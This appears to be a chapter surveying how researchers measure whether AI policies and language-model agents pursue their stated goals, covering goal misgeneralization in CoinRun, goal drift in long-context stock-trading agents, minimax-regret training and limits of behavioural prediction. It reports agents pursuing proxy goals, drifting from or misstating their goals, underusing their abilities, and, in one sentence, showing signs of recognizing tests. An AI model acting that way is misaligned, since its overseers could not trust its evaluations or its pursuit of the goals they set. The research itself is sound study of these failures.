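### The ratio of two sampling methods

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare a policy with a whole class of goals instead of one named goal. One way to draw a policy is to pick its actions uniformly at random. Another is to draw a random reward function and then take a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Their score is

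G(π) = P(π | drawn through rewards) / P(π | drawn uniformly).

A policy with G above 1 is more typical of policies that maximize a reward than of random ones. Counting all reward functions is impractical, but G can be estimated by generating equal numbers of reward-maximizing and random policies and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability c that a policy came from maximizing a reward, then by Bayes' rule G = c/(1 − c). For example, c = 0.8 gives G = 4.

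The classifier worked in small decision problems with ten states, where the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state forever. It did poorly at telling policies for rewards in a few places from policies for rewards everywhere. When the transitions between states were random, nearly every policy was about equally likely to be optimal for some reward, so the classifier had little to detect. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B, scoring either every token of its text or just one random token per passage. A classifier trained on the models' activations told the two versions apart, including on a second set of math problems. This shows that the classifier can detect a difference in training, but it is weak evidence that the one-token models were more goal-directed.

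The fruit table shows why this ratio can't settle which goal a policy pursues. With four combinations of color and goal and two fruits, there are 16 deterministic policies. If each combination has its own random reward for each fruit, all 16 are equally likely to be optimal, and G is 1 for the tracker, the cue follower and the contrary policy. If the reward depends only on which fruit the robot ends up with, the only optimal policies are "always apple" and "always banana", which each have G = 8, while the tracker has G = 0.

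To address the question with this method, an experimenter could instead train the classifier to distinguish networks trained to fetch the named fruit from networks trained to fetch the matching fruit. The ratio would then compare the two explanations directly, but its accuracy would depend on how well the sampled networks represent the policies that pursue each goal.

### Goal-directedness relative to capability

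MEG and the sampling ratio both treat incompetence as weak evidence of a goal, which raises again the objection that a policy may fail for lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, divide by what the system could have achieved:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_capable] − E[R_random]).

Here R_π is the system's return on the task, R_random is the return from random actions, and R_capable is the return the system would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose random actions build block towers averaging 14 cm, and a model that could build a 17 cm tower builds one of 15.5 cm. Its score is (15.5 − 14)/(17 − 14) = 0.5. A model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if its abilities are weak.

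To estimate R_capable, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested the models on each subtask separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. The subtask was only to report the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues recorded each model's errors on this subtask, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block as carefully as it had in the subtask. The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, to build those towers despite random disturbances, and to do all of this with unknown block heights.

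The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered two models from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three from Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Most models did not use their abilities fully, although no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

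The score also differed from task success. No model solved the task with disturbances perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed close to the limit of their abilities on it. The two GPT-4 models built requested towers almost without error when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, so the score may reflect something stable about each model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities.

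These results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's responses.

At the fruit table, the return is 1 for the named fruit and 0 otherwise. A random choice averages 0.5, and full skill gives 1. The capability-corrected score sets random choice to 0 and full skill to 1, so the tracker scores 1 and the contrary policy scores −1. The cue follower scores 0.9 at the training frequencies but 0 in the crossed set, and the mixed policy drops from 0.92 to 0.2. Conflicting episodes are therefore still needed after correcting for capability.

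The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A score of 0.5 could mean that a model pursues its goal only weakly, or that it pursues both the goal and brevity. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by adding a single action that returns the average of twenty readings. A model held back only by its training for brevity would use that action and build the taller tower.

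The estimate of capability also depends on the subtasks requiring less motivation than the full task, and on the model understanding how they fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models almost always understood this, though on three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best one.

### A useless key in a maze

Arghal and colleagues also ran behavioral tests of rival explanations on the language model they had probed for a map of its maze. One rival explanation is that the model tends to move in a particular direction, a habit it might have learned if most mazes in its training data had the exit at the lower right. They changed each of 300 mazes in four ways that keep the length of the shortest route the same: reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, exchanging its rows and columns, and swapping the start with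 the goal. None of the changes made a significant difference to the share of mazes solved or the share of optimal moves.

A directional habit would have failed when the maze turned, so the result is evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether cues inside the maze guided the behavior, because those cues moved with the goal.

Arghal and colleagues then added an object that looks like a goal. In mazes where a locked door blocked the way, the agent had to fetch a key, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The moves wasted on the key were only about 2% of all moves, so they would barely change an overall average.

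The 75% needs a baseline for comparison. In an open grid, about half of all random moves bring the agent closer to any given cell, so the baseline could be near 50%. Counting how many mistakes went toward an empty cell in the same place would measure it. The prompt also told the agent that keys open doors and that it must pick up the key before opening a door. Some of the attraction may come from those sentences and not from the association between keys and progress in games, which Arghal and colleagues suggest as the cause. Removing the sentences from the prompt would show how much each contributes.

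In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one passed over a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The stated goal can't explain a preference between equally short routes. But the agent may have favored that route even without the key, and the matched mazes without a key could show this if Arghal and colleagues reported how often it took the same route there.

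### Rivals that nobody thought of

These tests all compare the stated goal with a list of alternatives, and that list is never complete. In the running example, the apple is always on the left. A policy that reaches left when the instruction is "apple" and right when it is "banana" behaves exactly like the tracker in all four crossed cells and gets the same MEG for the named fruit, but it would deliver the wrong fruit if the two were swapped. Crossing position as well as color takes eight cells, and each additional two-valued feature doubles the number.

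Scoring more candidate goals doesn't by itself show which one explains a policy's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues note that if utility can depend on a policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. But if the list of goals leaves out the variable the policy actually optimizes, the score is misleadingly low. They limit the list by choosing which outcomes count, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. Either choice is a judgment by the experimenter that can't be tested against the policy's behavior.

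Some rival explanations are hard to rule out because they describe steps toward the stated goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the policy scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. A robot that puts the named fruit on a plate must therefore score at least as high for gripping the fruit as for plating it. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter has to break the link between them, for example by starting with the named fruit already on the plate, where a robot that aims only to grip it will still pick it up.

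According to Arghal and colleagues, behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, chooses optimally and generalizes perfectly, and the observer can freely design new environments for it. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

A measure can exclude only the rival explanations it was tested against, but one experiment can exclude many of them. If the experimenter picks the instruction at random in every episode, no feature of the scene predicts it, including features that nobody listed. Any remaining link between instruction and movement then has to come from the instruction. Randomization can't exclude explanations in which the policy responds to the instruction by a rule that happens to match the goal in every tested scene, such as reaching left for "apple". MacDermott and colleagues suggest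 that interventions on the environment may distinguish such spurious goals from true ones, since a spurious goal may stop predicting the behavior when conditions change.

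## What happens to the measures under distribution shift

An experimenter measures a policy under one set of conditions, and people then use it under others. The difference between the two is called distribution shift. At the fruit table it can take four forms:

- *The link between goal and cue changes.* Green tables used to go with "apple" and now go with either fruit equally often.
- *The goals are new.* Someone asks for a pear.
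- *The situations are new.* The robot works in another kitchen, at a blue table.
- *The context has grown long.* The policy has a long record of its own earlier steps to go on, and that record may suggest a different goal from the stated one.

Real changes of use often combine several of these, and each measure is vulnerable to different ones.

### Where each measure stops holding

A goal swap deliberately changes the link between goal and cue, so its result stays mostly valid if that link changes later. New goals and situations are a bigger problem, because an adherence rate covers only the goals and scenes that the experimenter sampled. If the robot later fails to fetch a pear, the request may be too unfamiliar for it to carry out. Swapping the goal at the start of an episode also gives no evidence about whether the policy follows its goal in a long context.

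Mutual information changes with the link between goal and cue even if the policy stays the same, because it depends on how often each goal occurs in each situation. Estimates that rely on a classifier don't apply to new goals, since a classifier trained to choose between "apple" and "banana" can't assign any probability to "pear". A long context lowers the observed quantity, as a half-finished reach does, because the earlier steps already reveal the goal.

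Attribution describes a network's response near one input, or along the line between two. It may not hold in new situations because the response can be steep in one place and flat in another. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks in Breakout, the regions that attribution highlighted changed, but those agents had no stated goal. There seems to be no direct test of whether a patching result for the goal input still holds when the scene changes.

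A probe learns which direction in the activations separated the goals in its training data. In a new situation, that direction may represent something else. If milk was always in a refrigerator in the training data, the direction for "milk" may partly represent the refrigerator. There also seems to be no evidence on this for goals, since Jiang and colleagues tested their probes only on scenes and objects that appeared in training. An experimenter could apply the old probe and a newly trained one to activations from the new situation. If only the new probe succeeded, the network would still encode the goal, but in a different form.

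Scoring behavior against rival goals works better when the link between goal and cue changes, because the rivals then predict different actions, as they do in a crossed design. The measure can fail in new situations where two explanations that agreed in every tested scene, such as "take the apple" and "reach left", predict different actions. In a long context, continuing whatever the record of the run shows becomes another rival, which hardly exists at the start.

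### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the team put it at a random place that the agent could reach.

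In the test levels, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider pursuing the wrong goal more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes.

These agents received no separate description of the task. The coin's position in the image specified where to go, so moving the coin was a goal swap. The end of the level, which was the cue, stayed in place.

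The team then trained more agents with the coin at a random place in a small share of the levels. A share of 2% greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. They also calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than such a policy would. The coin therefore probably influenced the agent somewhat, much as the stated goal influences the mixed policy at the fruit table.

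The agent might have been heading for the wall beside which the coin had always lain, rather than just running to the right. Some evidence from the agent's critic favored this explanation. During training, the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and another part of the agent, the actor, learns to choose actions that raise the estimate. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

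To test whether the agent had learned to run to the right or to go to the wall, the team made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits running to the right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The gradient maps were misleading about the agent's behavior because they described the critic, and the actor had learned something else.

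Other games produced other kinds of wrong goal. In one maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both objects were new to the agent, and the training reward doesn't settle which was the right one. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

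Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test, which compares two explanations of a policy's path. Either the policy is an agent pursuing some reward, or it is a device, meaning a fixed program without an aim. They count a policy as misgeneralizing if the agent explanation makes its paths more probable than the device explanation does, but the policy earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world, the probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 both for a policy that went to the goal's new location and for one that went to the old location, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. A high probability therefore doesn't distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, which is why the test also has to include the reward earned. They add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

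### How rare the conflicts in training can be

At the fruit table, color and goal conflict in 5% of training episodes, and the CoinRun result raises the question of whether that is enough to teach a policy to follow its goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In their terms, a proxy goal is a wrong goal that usually leads to the same behavior as the intended one, such as "go to the corner" when the cheese is usually in the corner. A distinguishing level is a level where pursuing the proxy can lead to poor results on the intended goal, and α is the share of such levels in training.

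The fruit table illustrates their first theorem. The return in each episode lies between 0 and 1, so a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average. Real training stops within some margin ε of the optimum rather than exactly at it, so if α is no larger than ε, training can stop at such a policy. The cue follower scores 0.95 and the tracker scores 1, so a training run that may stop 0.05 short of the best possible score can end with either. The theorem shows that this can happen, but how often it does depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

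The team trained agents with α set to 0, to values between 0.001% and 10%, and to 100%, and tested them only on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, began to produce the intended behavior. The last row is the earlier CoinRun result, where 2% was the smallest positive share Langosco and colleagues tested.

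| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Run to the right | At most 2% |

Below these shares, the maze agents still did well on ordinary levels but earned a high return for the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, so they had learned the skill but not the goal. The share needed differed tenfold between two mazes with the same mouse and cheese. The make-up of the training data is therefore a weak predictor of whether a policy depends on its goal, and an experimenter has to test the policy itself.

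The team's remedy is to change what training optimizes. Regret is the gap between the best return possible in a level θ and the return that the policy gets there:

G(π;θ) = max_π′ V(π′;θ) − V(π;θ).

In minimax-regret training, the policy learns on levels that an adversary chooses to maximize the policy's regret. The adversary would give the cue follower only episodes in which color and goal conflict, because the cue follower fails every one of them. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the best score on this objective is also within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels, provided that training can include distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them.

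In practice, the adversary has to find those levels. One method stores levels with high regret and replays them, and a stronger method, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of both methods led to the intended goal when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10%. With the exact regret of each level, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But exact regret is rarely available, and in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training. The method estimates the best possible return from high returns the agent achieves by chance, and the agent seldom achieves them.

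Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual policies in a single maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed while moving the cheese among 122 positions. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, or the training method improved, the mouse found the cheese at more of these positions. For a policy that finds the cheese at only some positions, an experimenter who tried just a handful could get a high or a low adherence rate depending on which ones they chose.

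### Goal drift in long contexts

For language-model agents, the most studied shift is the growth of the context. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over a long run. *Technical Report* tests for it in two ways in its stock-market experiments. In the first, the agent manages a fund for 30 simulated quarters while it receives news articles and emails that encourage the opposite goal but never instruct it to switch. In the second, the system prompt tells the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches $5 billion and then to minimize emissions. The agent has to check the fund's size itself to know when to switch. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or about 90,000 tokens.

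The team calculated two scores by comparing each test run with a baseline run of the same agent without pressure or a temporary goal. Drift through action is the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its goal in the baseline, minus the same share in the test. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much larger a share of the final portfolio consists of stocks suited to the temporary goal, which the agent should have sold, than in the baseline. An agent that put half its money into the wrong stocks in both runs would score zero, so a low drift score does not imply a high adherence rate.

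The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, with 20 runs per condition. Under pressure, when the prompt only stated the goal, drift through action was between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. That wording was not enough after a long temporary phase, as GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its new money into the right stocks in all 240 runs and failed to sell some of the old ones only in the hardest conditions.

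Text length did not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When the team replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random strings and kept the other messages, drift grew with the number of such examples. This suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier responses, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

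At the end of the runs with a temporary goal, the team asked each agent to state the goal it was following, and a language model sorted the answers. In general, agents that drifted more also misstated their goal more often. But after 32 and 64 quarters without outside pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both scores and stated a drifted goal less often, so ranking the two by their answers would have reversed their order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal, even though it had left a few old stocks unsold. Each agent also answered with the whole record in view, so its answer may partly describe that record rather than whatever guided its choices.

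Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test with models released in 2025. Over 30 quarters, all of them showed practically no drift, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The team then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 quarters in which it had drifted, and continue for ten more under the same prompt:

- Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally adopted the drift and increased it.
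- The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it fully.
- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the stated goal consistently.

When the inherited transcript included a 32-quarter phase with a different goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift.

The pressure test could not have predicted this. An agent that pursues profit from the first quarter builds a record of profit-seeking that matches its prompt. From then on, an agent that follows its prompt and one that copies its record make the same investments. Their investments differ only when the record conflicts with the prompt, as it does after a takeover.

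A further experiment swapped the goal in a long context, which again put the stated goal in conflict with the agent's own record. Menon and colleagues let each agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt as if it had always asked for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although neither had drifted under pressure. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models switched to low emissions. An agent can therefore stay steady under pressure because it follows the stated goal or because it repeats its earlier behavior, and in the second case it is also hard to redirect.

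Some of the measured drift comes from the portfolio that the new agent inherits along with the transcript. The score counts everything the fund holds, so an agent that invests all new money correctly but sells nothing still appears to drift. When the prompt did not explicitly require the agent to reinvest existing holdings, GPT-5-mini also failed to return fully to its goal. In the emergency room, where there are no old holdings to sell, most models recovered completely after a takeover, and only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift in the pressure version. The experiments used ten runs per condition in the market and five in the emergency room, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

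A policy that can recognize a test may behave differently during it, and Menon and colleagues found signs of such recognition in some of their agents' transcripts.

### A visual test that changed the instruction

A test can introduce a shift that the experimenter did not intend. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark extends the four LIBERO suites with 10,030 variants to measure how well robot policies cope with changes such as a different camera angle, different lighting or sensor noise. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *La-JEPA* that the benchmark's released evaluation program also altered the instruction in 8,493 of the variants (85%) by appending the settings of the visual change. For example, the instruction to put a bowl on a plate ended with "light 1" in one lighting variant, and the instruction to put the soup in the basket ended with a string of numbers in one camera variant.

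Most variants therefore changed the image and the goal text at once. Clémente and colleagues restored the original instructions and ran the openly available policies again:

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, altered instructions | LIBERO-Plus, corrected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 97.6% | 51.5% | 70.8% |
| La-JEPA, smallest version | 97.9% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 80.8% | 84.9% |
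| StarVLA | 96.9% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| NowWAM | 98.4% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

FastWAM appeared to lose 46.1 points when the scenes changed, but 19.3 of those points, or about 42%, came from the altered text. For StarVLA, the text accounted for less than one point of a 20-point loss. Because the error varied by policy, an evaluator could not correct for it by subtracting a constant from every score, and it made some policies look much weaker at handling visual change than others. It also changed the ranking, since NowWAM led the largest version of La-JEPA by 2.1 points with the altered instructions but trailed it by 1.8 with the corrected ones. Clémente and colleagues built La-JEPA and so benefit from the correction, but anyone can inspect the instructions that the released program produces.

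FastWAM's drop in performance is not evidence that it follows its instructions, because the extra words did not state a different goal. The drop resembles the disruption that random sentences cause. FastWAM withstood random sentences better than three other policies in LIBERO's familiar Object scenes, but here a few stray numbers reduced its performance more than that of any other re-evaluated policy. Unfamiliar text may do more harm when the scene is unfamiliar too, though the two tests also differ in their tasks and in how they altered the text.

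NowWAM's unchanged score is also ambiguous, because a policy would get the same score both times if it read the instruction and disregarded the stray words, or if it ignored the instruction altogether. NowWAM must use its instructions in the Goal suite, since it could not otherwise average 98.4% on LIBERO, but the comparison doesn't show whether it uses them in the other three suites.

### What behavior proves about new conditions

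These failures might seem to call for more data on the policy's behavior before the shift. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that in some cases no amount of such data is enough. Their result depends on several premises:

1. The agent behaves as if it had a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relationships that yields a prediction for each decision.
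2. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
3. Its model is *grounded*, which means that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.
4. The observer sees the results of every decision in that environment, including the utility. The agent must therefore try each decision at least occasionally.

These premises favor the observer, because the agent is competent and its goal is known. The question is whether the observer can predict the agent's choice after something in the environment changes.

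Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The outcome Y is 1 if the treatment succeeds, and Z is 1 for the 40% of patients with a certain blood pressure. Among those patients, B always succeeds in the training data and A succeeds half the time. Now suppose a second drug sets Z to 1 for every patient. B looks like the obvious choice, but the data contain no information about how the other 60% of patients would respond once their blood pressure changes. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data equally well and give opposite answers:

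| Success rate when Z is 1 for everyone | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model chooses B, and an agent with the second chooses A. Both maximize the same utility, and their training behavior is indistinguishable.

The main theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, the outcome is 0 or 1 and the agent knows nothing else about the patient. The observer can then rule out decision d* if, for some other decision d,

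P_d(z, Y=1) + P_d*(z, Y=0) > 1.

Here P_d(z, Y=1) is the share of training cases under decision d in which the condition z held and the outcome was good, and P_d*(z, Y=0) is the share under d* in which z held and the outcome was bad. The cases in which z did not hold in training are unknown, so in the worst case d fails in all of them and d* succeeds in all of them. If d does better even then, every grounded agent prefers it to d*. In the medical example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out A and 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 for ruling out B. Neither exceeds 1, so the observer can't exclude either treatment.

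Neither share can exceed the share of training cases in which z held, so if the decision doesn't affect z, the sum can exceed 1 only if z held in more than half of training cases. When a shift makes a previously uncommon condition universal, the observer in this simple case can't rule anything out, however consistently the agent behaved. If z held in 90% of training cases, and d succeeded in 95% of those cases and d* failed in 95% of them, the sum would be 0.855 + 0.855 = 1.71, and the observer could rule out d*.

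Bellot and colleagues treat the utility as observed, so their theorem is about predicting choices, not recovering an unknown goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal has additional uncertainty. The result still matters for the measures because it implies that two policies can pursue the same stated goal, behave identically in training and choose differently after a shift, only because they have different models of the world. An experimenter who saw only the new choices might conclude that one of the policies had stopped pursuing its goal.

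The limit applies to inference from behavior in the old environment. An experimenter who can simulate giving every patient the second drug can observe which treatment the system chooses instead of predicting it. For shifts that the experimenter can't reproduce, Bellot and colleagues see a reason to study or design the agent's world model, since the agent's behavior in training doesn't determine that model.
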